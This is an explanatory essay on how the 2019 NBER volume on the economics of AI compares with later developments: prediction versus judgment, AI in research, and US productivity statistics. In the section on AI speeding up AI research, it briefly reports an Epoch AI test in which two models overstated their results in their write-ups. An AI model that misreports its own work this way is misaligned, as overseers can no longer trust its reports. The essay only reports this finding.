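# How the 2019 NBER volume The Economics of Artificial Intelligence held up after generative AI

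## What was the 2019 volume, and what followed it at the NBER?

*The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019) is a collection of 24 chapters in which economists consider how artificial intelligence might affect productivity, jobs, inequality, competition and their own research. It grew out of a conference that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization, held in Toronto in September 2017. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, all of the University of Toronto, organized the conference and edited the book.

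The contributors wrote four or five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI at the time recognized images, improved search engines and translated text. Language models, which generate text and computer code, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, came later. The 2019 volume records what many senior economists took for granted just before the technology changed. Many of them have kept publishing on the subject.

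### The Toronto meeting

The organizers' invitation asked economists to think back to 1995, when the internet "was about to begin transforming industries", and imagine how internet research would have gone if the leading people in the field had met then to plan it. The organizers wrote that AI now offered the same opportunity. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recount in their *Introduction* (2019), they wanted 30 leading economists to outline a research agenda for the next 20 years, more than half of which remain.

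Speakers wrote on topics within their own expertise, and each paper had a discussant. NBER's program for the *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* conference (2017) lists Paul Milgrom on market design, Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek on income distribution, and Google's chief economist Hal Varian on competition. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman served as a discussant, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, sat on a policy panel. The economists also had access to people building AI. At dinner on the first day they heard from Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, three AI researchers who then divided their time between universities and Google, Facebook and Apple respectively.

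The book does not match the program exactly. Joel Mokyr's historical paper was on the program but appeared elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose chapter on automation supplied the framework that participants debated at later conferences, are not on the program. The editors say they added a few papers on ideas raised in the general discussion.

### What the book contains

The editors sorted the chapters into four parts:

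- Part I treats AI as a general-purpose technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson ask why productivity statistics looked so weak while AI advanced so fast. The editors contribute their own model of prediction and judgment, and Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern study AI as a tool for scientific research.
- Part II, the longest, covers growth, jobs and inequality. Besides Acemoglu and Restrepo, it has Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones on economic growth, James Bessen on consumer demand, and Korinek and Stiglitz on who gains and who loses.
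- Part III is about regulation: Catherine Tucker on privacy, Goldfarb and Daniel Trefler on international trade, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on legal liability.
- Part IV turns to economics itself, with Susan Athey on machine learning as a research method and Manav Raj and Robert Seamans on the data that economists lacked.

The rest of the book relies heavily on the idea behind Part I, that AI is a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined such a technology in 1995 as one that spreads through a wide range of sectors, keeps improving, and enables other people's inventions. The editors' example is the electric motor, which reduced energy costs but raised productivity mostly by giving firms new freedom in how they designed factories and where they put them. An economist who classifies AI this way can draw on an existing history, in which the technology reaches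 nearly every industry but the benefits come only after costly reorganization. The classification was a bet in 2017, since AI had not yet spread widely, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conceded that no two such technologies are identical.

They also separated three things that people call AI. The first is machine learning, a branch of computational statistics. They described it as a tool of prediction, by which they meant using available information to fill in missing information, whether or not it concerns the future. Guessing what object a photograph shows therefore counts as prediction. The second is artificial general intelligence, a machine that equals or exceeds human intelligence. The third is automation, which they regarded as a possible result of AI rather than AI itself.

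Most chapters use the first meaning. The editors say no chapter focuses on the second, though several touch on it. Korinek and Stiglitz close their chapter with a speculative discussion of superhuman AI, which they expect would widen inequality further. Aghion and his coauthors consider an AI that improves itself, and argue that growth might still be held back by whatever is essential but hard to improve. Patrick Francois, commenting on their chapter, asked what would happen if humans could not do anything better than machines, and admitted that he found the AI scientists' views on this compelling. The editors did not commit to a timeline, and thought the possibility worth exploring regardless of whether it came "imminently, in a few decades, in a millennium, or never".

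Automation was prominent in the volume because AI had not spread widely enough for anyone to measure its effects. Authors could either work from pure theory or study a related technology instead, usually factory robots. Raj and Seamans reported that no public dataset on AI adoption existed, either for whole economies or for individual firms, and that the most complete source, a McKinsey Global Institute study, was closed to outside researchers. The robot data were also incomplete, because the standard source, shipment figures from the International Federation of Robotics, left out single-purpose machines and gave detail only on industrial robots.

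Evidence from robots is a thin basis for conclusions about software that does office work, because a robot on an assembly line replaces a fixed set of physical movements. The editors acknowledged that research on earlier technologies such as robots captured only part of AI's economic reach. They also had no measure of AI's improvement comparable to horsepower for engines or speed for chips.

### What kind of claims it makes

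The 2019 volume is hard to score as a set of forecasts because most of it consists of frameworks, illustrative scenarios and open questions, and few authors put a date on anything. The editors gave participants freedom for "informed speculation" and wrote that the book highlights, perhaps more than anything, "all that we don't know". Korinek and Stiglitz, for instance, work through a case in which shorter patents shift part of innovators' gains to workers under certain conditions, but they don't claim to know when those conditions will hold. Athey does finish with sixteen predictions, but they concern how machine learning will change the discipline of economics.

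Three assumptions are nevertheless specific enough to compare with what happened after 2022:

1. AI is a prediction technology, which makes prediction cheap and leaves people the judgment, that is, working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be.
2. Gains in productivity will come late, because firms must first reorganize around the technology.
3. Machines take over work task by task, and new tasks for people can offset the loss.

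Not every author held all three. In his chapter on the technology, Matt Taddy treated machine-learning prediction as one component of a true AI, and Kahneman doubted that there was much computers would remain unable to do. Henderson accepted the argument about slow reorganization but thought that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors might be underestimating how hard the transition would be for society. Bessen argued that the effect on jobs depends mainly on demand. If automation makes a product cheaper and people buy much more of it, employment in that industry can grow even though each unit takes less labor. Jeffrey Sachs expected owners of capital to take a rising share of income in sectors that automate. Because the chapters differ on mechanisms, a finding that contradicts one may well support another.

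### The later conferences

NBER made the Toronto meeting an annual event. The 2018 program already included work on occupational change and fake news, and a talk by the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. After the 2019 meeting, Goldfarb reported on the blog Digitopoly that Francois thought the task-based model, which treats production as a set of tasks done by labor or capital, had become the canonical framework for AI, while Bresnahan objected that it misses the bigger picture. Another attendee complained in The Gradient's *The Economics of AI Today* that most of the research equated AI with deep learning, the dominant form of machine learning, and treated AI progress as a shock from outside the economy.

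The 2019 volume's introduction was required reading at NBER's *Young Scholars Workshop on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). NBER held its main AI conferences online in 2020 and 2021, and the 2021 program grouped papers under debatable claims such as "AI will reduce the total number of jobs".

The first prominent study of a language model at these NBER conferences was initially described in terms of prediction. It was on the program for September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and examined a tool that suggested replies to customer-support agents. The slides for *Augmented Intelligence* (Raymond, Brynjolfsson and Li 2022) presented the tool as machine learning that finds out what the best agents do and predicts how they would behave. In 2023 the same three economists issued what is evidently the same study as *Generative AI at Work*, and *The Economics of Generative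 AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li 2024) described the tool as an assistant based on a large language model.

The second day of the 2022 meeting covered health care and led to a companion volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges* (2024). The volume's subjects include administrative costs, the future of the physician and the regulation of medical AI.

In 2023, "GPTs are GPTs" became the first paper on the main program to name large language models in its title. It covers how many jobs such models might affect, and its title puns on their technical name (generative pre-trained transformers) and the old abbreviation for general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan, who had helped define general-purpose technologies, was its discussant. On the same NBER program, Charles Jones weighed economic growth against the risk of human extinction, and Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve,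 gave the keynote, *Generative AI, Productivity, the Labor Market, and Choice Behavior* (Cook 2023).

NBER's conferences also covered subjects other than generative AI. The 2024 program leaned toward regulation, politics and national power, and none of its paper titles mentions language models. In its call for papers for the tenth conference, in September 2026, NBER asked for a particular focus on China.

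### The Stanford conference and the 2026 volume

A separate meeting at Stanford University on September 18 and 19, 2025 shifted the focus to transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the economy as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Agrawal organized it with Brynjolfsson and Korinek, and NBER lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft as its supporters.

*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, reports that Brynjolfsson opened by asking the participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI exists, and think through what follows in their own fields. He described the technology as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase he borrowed from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The three editors take this to mean millions of systems, each at or above the level of the brightest people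 in virtually every cognitive domain and each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human.

The contributors reasoned from a premise that the organizers had assigned. Restrepo's conclusion that labor's share of income approaches zero applies to a world that already has artificial general intelligence, and his chapter is not evidence that such a world is coming. It is unclear how likely the editors themselves think the premise is. They call it a "non-zero probability scenario", which commits them to very little, but they also write that humanity stands at the threshold of perhaps the largest economic change since the Industrial Revolution, and they cite AI company leaders who expect human-level systems in less than five years.

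The resulting book, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), contains sixteen studies in five parts. They start with the foundations of growth and measurement, then cover markets, labor, information and public policy. In the last chapter, Charles Jones asks how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz argue that economic statistics still miss much of what AI does, a complaint similar to the 2019 editors'.

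Twelve people wrote chapters in both books: Agrawal, Gans, Goldfarb, Athey, Brynjolfsson, Rock, Restrepo, Korinek, Stiglitz, Betsey Stevenson, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Acemoglu contributed only to the first. Several of the twelve returned to their old subjects under the new premise. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb first modeled cheap prediction and then "genius on demand". Stevenson first wrote about work and meaning in an age of AI, and then about what there is to fear once machines match human intelligence.

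An author who sounds more alarmed or more excited in 2026 than in 2019 has not necessarily changed their mind, since part of the difference comes from the assignment. But the choice of assignment does show a shift in focus, because every author now started from artificial general intelligence, which no chapter of the 2019 volume had put at its center. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe the earlier book as concerned mainly with narrow systems that excelled at specific tasks.

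The same three economists also wrote a successor to the Toronto agenda, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal 2025), which names nine "Grand Challenges". Growth, innovation and income distribution come from the 2019 volume, and its chapter on trade was a precursor to a fourth challenge, geoeconomics. The other five are decision-making power, information flows, human well-being, the course of the transition, and AI's safety risks. The 2019 volume had no chapter on safety. It did have chapters on privacy and legal liability, but neither is a separate challenge in the new agenda.

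## Was it right to treat AI as a prediction technology?

In chapter 3 of the 2019 volume, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued that AI is a prediction technology. They applied standard economic reasoning: when an input gets cheaper, people use more of it, buy less of what it replaces, and pay more for what they need alongside it. Cheaper machine prediction should therefore replace human prediction and make human judgment more valuable. Their description of AI as prediction has held up well since ChatGPT, but their claim about judgment is in more doubt because machines can learn some judgment too.

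### How the model works

Chapter 3 drops economists' usual assumption that people facing a decision already know what each outcome is worth to them. As Agrawal and colleagues explain in the volume's introduction, the person in their model starts out unsure how much a gamble would pay or cost under different circumstances, and finding out takes effort.

Suppose someone must choose between a safe action, which pays 0 whatever happens, and a risky one, which pays 10 in a good state of the world and loses 20 in a bad one. The good state has a probability of 0.6. Without a forecast, the risky action is worth on average

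0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2,

so the safe action is better. With a perfect forecast, the person takes the risk only when the good state is coming, and the expected value rises to

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The forecast is worth 6, but only to someone who knows the payoffs. A person who doesn't know them learns which state is coming but not whether to act, so they stick to the safe action and get 0. Someone who knows the payoffs but has no forecast also gets 0. In this example, prediction and judgment are worth 6 together and nothing alone, an extreme case of what economists call complements.

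Judgment also determines how accurate a forecast has to be to be worth acting on. If the forecast is right with probability *a* in either state, acting on it is worth 14*a* − 8, which is positive once *a* passes about 57%. If the possible loss is 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold rises to about 99.3%.

Andrea Prat, commenting on the chapter, gave the example of university admissions. An algorithm can learn from past records which applicants will get high grades, but the university may never have worked out what students with high grades contribute to its long-term goals.

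Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a working paper about jobs, that better prediction sometimes makes it worthwhile to automate the decision too. Lawyers who use software to predict how a court will classify a client's income still choose what to do about it. But a car that detects a coming crash a fraction of a second before its driver could is much more useful if it also brakes. When a decision is automated, someone must specify what the machine should do for each prediction. Developers of self-driving cars were already avoiding some of that work by recording human drivers and training software to predict what a driver would do. Such software picks up some of the driver's judgment, which blurs chapter 3's division of labor between machine prediction and human judgment.

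### The defense after ChatGPT

Two years after ChatGPT's release, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) restated their position for managers in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*. They argued that tools that write and draw are still prediction engines, and that firms need relevant data and good judgment to get value from them.

Prediction is a mostly accurate description of how language models work. A model takes the text so far, assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This counts as prediction in the 2019 volume's sense because it fills in missing information. Later training complicates the description, because developers reward the model for answers that people or automatic tests rate highly. The model still calculates probabilities for the next token, but after this training they reflect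 what scores well as much as what usually follows.

The framework also still produces non-obvious results. Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, model AI as making a rough prediction that people then verify and combine with other information. They find that simply maximizing a model's accuracy is generally the wrong goal for developers, because the model's value depends on what users do with its output.

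Gans and Goldfarb did not foresee what prediction could do with language. Gans told UX Magazine that it happened "beyond anyone's wildest expectations", and that their main example around 2017 had been the self-driving car. In the Justified Posteriors podcast episode *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping Economics*, Goldfarb says he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He adds that self-driving vehicles took longer than he expected and that radiologists are still at work.

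Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb already knew that software could treat writing as prediction, because they had seen it in a limited form. Their 2019 working paper describes Smart Reply, a Gmail feature that predicts three possible answers to an incoming email. Within weeks of Google making it a default in 2018, Smart Reply was producing 10% of all Gmail responses. They were surprised by how good such software became and how soon.

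Goldfarb now thinks he and his coauthors emphasized the wrong part of their theory in *Prediction Machines* (2018). The book advised managers to look for prediction problems in their organizations, and then for the data and judgment to go with them. It also pointed out that people find unplanned uses for an input when it becomes cheap. For example, when computers made arithmetic cheap, people turned music and images into arithmetic problems. Goldfarb says that point was "maybe the biggest one", and that looking for prediction problems is "not really how we think about using AI today".

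This is a large concession, because if essays, computer programs and mathematical proofs all count as prediction, knowing that AI is a prediction technology isn't enough to tell which tasks it will take over next. In the same interview Seth Benzell, one of the hosts, suggested that people might remain better than AI at noticing when a situation has fundamentally changed. His example was a crowd carrying umbrellas as a protest, when umbrellas had always meant rain. Goldfarb answered that a machine fooled by this would have made a bad prediction. That may be true, but by that standard almost any mistake would count as a bad prediction.

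### Does judgment stay with people?

Even if AI works entirely by prediction, people may not keep the role of judgment. Their choices reveal their judgments, and a machine can learn from records of those choices.

Kahneman made this objection at the Toronto conference. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) saw no reason why only humans should do what the economists called judgment and he called evaluation. He argued that people are noisy, meaning that they often respond differently when shown the same thing twice. He thought a program that had watched someone's choices could choose better on that person's behalf because it would be consistent. He cited research in which clinicians made many predictions and researchers fitted a simple equation to each clinician's answers. The equation predicted the actual outcomes better than the clinician did,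 even though it only imitated the clinician.

Kahneman's evidence is stronger for forecasts than for values. The clinicians were estimating something with a right answer, so removing the noise brought them closer to it. Preferences can't be checked that way, so a consistent copy of someone's past choices may be an improvement or may only reproduce what the person used to want. But Kahneman looked further ahead than the chapter did. He thought it was premature to set limits on AI when the field was "really at the very beginning", and told the audience to imagine it in fifty years. Agrawal opened the 2025 Stanford conference by reading from these remarks, and he and his colleagues call them "remarkably prescient" in the introduction to the 2026 volume.

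The authors of chapter 3 no longer all put the point in the same way. In a conversation with Jim Euchner that shares the 2019 volume's title, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal maintained that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs. Goldfarb told Justified Posteriors that "in principle, with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment". He credited the idea to Prat's comment, although the passage from Prat that the editors quoted in 2019 is about what AI cannot answer. Goldfarb does see limits. The data may never exist, tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened under the choice not taken. (Andrey Fradkin, the other host, pointed out that humans have that last problem too, and Goldfarb agreed.)

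As an example of judgment that survives, Goldfarb describes the head of AI at a large healthcare organization. Five years ago this executive built tools. Now 20 or more people a week pitch products, and the executive picks one or two, knowing which decisions the staff will hand over and who has the power to resist. Goldfarb adds that an organization hands over some of its own judgment when it chooses an AI vendor, because the vendor has already made choices about what matters.

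Maximilian Kasy, an economist who works on machine learning, thinks the emphasis on a human decision-maker is misplaced. In *Book review* (Kasy, 2026), a review of Gans's recent textbook, he points out that machine learning starts from an objective and a set of possible actions, so engineers always build algorithms as automated decision-makers, typically with no human in the loop. He also wants economists to ask whose objectives the algorithms serve. Social media companies rank posts to maximize engagement and advertising revenue. If that harms users or democracy, the cause is a conflict of interest, which better judgment by the companies' engineers would not remove.

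AI agents make Kasy's description look more apt than it would have in 2019. Most of the software that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb described produced a forecast for someone to act on. An agent told to fix a bug in a program chooses which files to read, which explanation to try first, and when the result is good enough to stop. Each choice means weighing outcomes, which is judgment by the 2019 definition. Goldfarb replies, correctly, that people must still tell an agent what they want and check on it now and then, but this leaves them a much smaller share of the judgment than they had in chapter 3.

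On current evidence, the share isn't zero. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by humans.

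Picking out key findings requires knowing what matters, so this result partly supports the theory of prediction and judgment. But Epoch's staff set the standard, and any outsider, human or AI, would be at some disadvantage in guessing what they value. The models also reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. Those are failures of originality and persistence, which don't obviously fit a theory with only prediction and judgment. The trial is good evidence that judgment was still scarce in late 2026, but Kahneman's argument, if it is right, is a reason not to count on that lasting.

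### From cheap prediction to "genius on demand"

By 2025, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb were modeling AI as something more capable than a prediction tool. In *Genius on Demand* (2025), they examine how Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" would affect two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers extrapolate from existing knowledge, like a paralegal applying precedent to an ordinary case. Geniuses produce new knowledge, like a senior attorney developing a novel legal theory.

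Questions in the model lie along a line of length 1, and people know the answer to just one of them, in the middle. The value of an answer depends on the question's distance *d* from that point:

- A routine worker's answer is worth 1 − *d*/*q*. Beyond the distance *q*, guessing is so unreliable that the worker does better to give no answer.
- A genius always finds the exact answer, but the effort grows with the square of the distance, so the net value is 1 − η*d*², where η measures how costly new knowledge is.
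- An AI genius works the same way, with a cost at least as high as a human genius's. AI geniuses are therefore never better than human ones, but their supply is effectively unlimited.

With *q* = 0.4, and with costs of 2 for human geniuses and 3 for AI (numbers chosen only for illustration), the values are:

| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
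| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Before AI arrives, a manager assigns the few human geniuses to the questions where they add the most compared with a routine worker. With these numbers, those questions are at a distance of 0.4, the point where routine workers give up. Questions farther out would also go unanswered without a genius, but they take more effort to answer.

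In the short run, managers leave routine work unchanged because contracts and habits are slow to change. AI takes over the easier questions that human geniuses used to handle, along with some that nobody had answered. Human geniuses move to the most distant of their old questions, since their lead over AI grows with distance, from 0.01 in the table's top row to 0.25 in the bottom row. In the 2026 volume's introduction, Agrawal and colleagues add that firms underuse the new geniuses at first because most workflows avoid the unusual problems that geniuses are good at.

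In the long run the manager gives every question to whoever answers it best, and routine workers are left with none if AI's cost is no higher than 1/*q*², or 6.25 in the example. Even an AI twice as costly as the one in the table would displace them. The authors assume that *q* is below one half, so the threshold is always above 4. Any AI with a cost of 4 or less can answer every question on the line without a net loss, so an AI that competent always displaces the routine workers. The result therefore depends heavily on what the authors assume about AI, including its unlimited supply, and the model has no price for computing beyond the cost parameter.

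This model leaves out judgment in the 2019 sense, because everyone in it knows what a right or wrong answer is worth, which chapter 3 did not assume. *Genius on Demand* doesn't refute the earlier claim about judgment, but it is much less reassuring. In chapter 3, cheap AI raised the value of an ordinary decision-maker's judgment, whereas here the ordinary knowledge worker loses. The people who remain are rare geniuses working far from what is known and perhaps the manager who assigns the questions, although the authors say a triage system might do that too. The paper closes by calling for research on AI as a tool that people use, in which human "ethical judgment" would matter again.

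### AI as a method of invention

In another chapter in the same part of the 2019 volume, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern argued that AI could be a general-purpose research tool, which would matter more than any single product because it would lower the cost of making discoveries in many fields. They assembled what they believed was the first systematic database of scientific papers and patents in AI, and found a rapid shift toward applying machine learning outside computer science, particularly after 2009. They expected companies to race for control of large datasets and specialized algorithms.

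Papers and patents show that researchers were using the technology, but they can't show that discoveries were coming faster. In his comment, Matthew Mitchell also asked whether AI would turn out to be a technology for innovation or "a very efficient method of imitation". He thought the answer mattered for policy, because cheaper innovation would often weaken the case for strong patents and cheaper imitation would typically strengthen it.

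AI is now producing new results in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the fastest way to multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps. As Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the system can't have been repeating the accepted view. OpenAI also released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (November 2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization.

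These results go far beyond the examples in chapter 3, but the chapter's model helps explain why they came in mathematics. A proof is either valid or not, and software can often check it, so nobody has to judge what each outcome is worth. When the payoff is that clear, machines can make the decisions as well as the predictions. The remaining judgment was which problems were important, and mathematicians had agreed on that years earlier.

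The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is less consistent. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up likely comes from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

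Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, saw no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). METR and DeepMind could both be right, since they describe different companies and used different measures. DeepMind's report is harder to reconcile with Kavukcuoglu's later statement.

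*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested Mitchell's question more directly. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently devised and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores don't show whether they were inventing or imitating.

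## Did productivity grow as the volume expected?

US labor productivity (output per hour worked) has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the 2010s, as chapter 1 of the 2019 volume gave reason to expect. It is much less clear that AI is the cause. The acceleration began before companies had spent much on AI, and economists have so far mostly found AI's contribution to be small or uncertain.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), the volume's first chapter, set out to explain why productivity growth was already slow, and argued that this was compatible with much faster growth later. It didn't predict when growth would speed up, and said that earlier booms were "no guarantee" of another.

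### Why growth was slow while AI improved

The error rate of image-recognition software on a standard test fell from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, about the human level. Yet US labor productivity grew only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, less than half the 2.8% rate from 1995 to 2004. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries with comparable data. The economist Robert Solow had noticed a similar mismatch in 1987, when computers were widespread but their effect didn't show up in the productivity statistics.

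Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered four explanations. First, the hopes for AI might be false, as they had been for cheap nuclear power. Second, official statistics might miss the benefits, since people spend hours on free apps that add little to GDP. But several studies had found that mismeasurement explained little of the slowdown, and statistics had missed benefits in earlier eras too. Third, a few firms might be collecting the gains and wasting much of them in fights over who got what. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time were online advertising and automated trading, where one firm's profit is often another's loss. They found the evidence for this third explanation suggestive but indirect.

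They preferred the fourth explanation, that a general-purpose technology is slow to raise productivity because firms must first build up enough of it and then reorganize around it. At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began. The factory redesigns that brought most of the gains took as long as thirty years to spread. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had found that the productivity benefits of a firm's computer investment peaked after about seven years.

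The authors also checked whether one slow decade predicts another, using US data since 1948, and found that it hardly does. When growth was one percentage point higher in one decade, it was less than 0.1 points higher in the next, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow growth in the past was therefore not a reason for pessimism about the next decade, but any case for optimism had to rest on the technology itself.

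### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization also distorts the statistics. Suppose a company pays some of its staff to redesign its work around AI. Their wages count as a cost, but the new way of working doesn't count as output, although a new office building would. The error changes over time:

1. While firms are rapidly increasing this hidden investment, they use labor and equipment to make something that statisticians don't record, so measured productivity growth is too low.
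2. As the investment levels off, the understatement fades.
3. The redesigned companies produce more. Statisticians see the extra output but not the hidden capital behind it, and credit the difference to productivity. Measured growth is now too high.
4. Once the hidden capital stops growing, the measured figure is right again.

On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J. For total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, the authors' formula is

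measured growth − true growth = (*rK*/*Y*) × growth of *K* − (*zI*/*Y*) × growth of *I*.

Here *K* is the stock of hidden capital and *r* its rental price, *I* is new hidden investment and *z* its price, and *Y* is measured output. With the authors' illustrative numbers, measured growth is about 0.6 percentage points too low in each of the first two years, roughly right in the third, and about 0.3 points too high in the sixth, when the overstatement peaks.

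"Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox" uses self-driving cars as its real-world example. Companies had invested about $80 billion in them from 2014 to 2017 and had almost nothing to sell yet. The paper calculates that this alone could have lowered measured labor productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year.

The J-curve makes the theory hard to refute, because it is consistent with both slow growth while firms are still investing and fast growth once the investment yields returns. In a reassessment of the evidence, Syverson (2026) reports that the understatement lasted well beyond a decade for some earlier technologies. He adds that even persistently slow measured growth would not rule out an effect from AI. If so, national statistics could take a very long time to settle the argument.

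### Drivers and call centers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues worked through two scenarios to show that existing technology could meaningfully raise productivity growth. In 2016, American businesses employed 3.5 million drivers out of 122 million private workers outside farming. If self-driving vehicles reduced the number of drivers needed to 1.5 million, the economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers. Output per worker would rise by 1.7% (122/120). Spread over ten years, that would add about 0.17 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

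The other scenario concerned the 2.2 million people in call centers. If AI reduced their number by 60%, or 1.3 million, US labor productivity would rise by about 1%, or 0.1 points a year over a decade. Together, the two scenarios would add roughly 0.27 points a year. The Congressional Budget Office had just cut its ten-year forecast for productivity growth from 1.8% to 1.5%, so automating most of two occupations would have nearly offset the cut.

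The authors didn't say when either decade would start. They also cited a more cautious forecast by Frank Levy, who expected the number of long-distance truckers to grow by about 2% between 2014 and 2024 despite automation, and customer-service employment to stay flat. Self-driving technology has since taken longer than Goldfarb, for one, expected.

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, provided a field test in customer service, though of a different kind of AI use. It studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which allowed a comparison between agents who had it and those still waiting. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2023) that productivity rose by about 14% on average, and by about 35% among the least experienced agents within a couple of months. Customers were also more satisfied and agents were less likely to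 quit.

But in the study, a person still talked to the customer. If all 2.2 million call-center workers became 14% more productive, employers could handle the same calls with about 270,000 fewer people, roughly a fifth of the reduction in the scenario. The study is good evidence that generative AI can raise productivity in a real workplace without a decade of reorganization. It doesn't show that AI can do most of the work alone, as the scenario required.

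### Growth since 2019

Labor productivity outside farming grew 2.2% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on November 5. In the previous business cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, it grew 1.5% a year, the same rate as in the official forecast that chapter 1 cites. Had productivity kept growing at 1.5% since 2019, output per hour would now be 4% to 5% lower.

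Productivity growth has recovered from an unusually weak period to 2.2% a year, its average since 1947. Syverson calculates that if the faster rate lasted a decade, GDP per person would end up about 7% higher than otherwise. Earlier general-purpose technologies raised labor productivity growth above 2.5% a year for a decade or longer.

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon, an economist known for his pessimism about growth, that productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Andrew McAfee, who has written books with Brynjolfsson and founded a company with him and Rock, quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Gordon pointed out that the average in the 2010s had been only 1.1%. The stake is $400, and Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (2025) that it was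 "more of a reputational bet".

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Gordon would win only if productivity growth averaged about 1% a year or less from now until the end of 2029, which is slower than in the 2010s.

A win for Brynjolfsson would not prove that AI caused the growth. Gordon and Sayed (2024) argue that productivity growth in the 2010s looked weaker than it was because firms had cut staff in the recession and then rehired. They estimate that without this effect, productivity would have grown 1.9% a year instead of 1.1%. If they are right, the underlying rate was above the bet's threshold before generative AI existed.

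### How much of the growth comes from AI?

The timing is the best evidence against AI as the original cause. Syverson dates the faster growth to mid-2022, after the pandemic's distortions had faded and while AI investment was still small relative to the economy. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, which could explain the start of the acceleration. AI might have begun contributing later. By 2025, spending on AI infrastructure was obvious in national investment figures.

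Syverson also compared the change in each sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of its firms using AI, weighted by employment. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail is the main exception, since it improved a lot but used little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector puts the result on "thin statistical ice".

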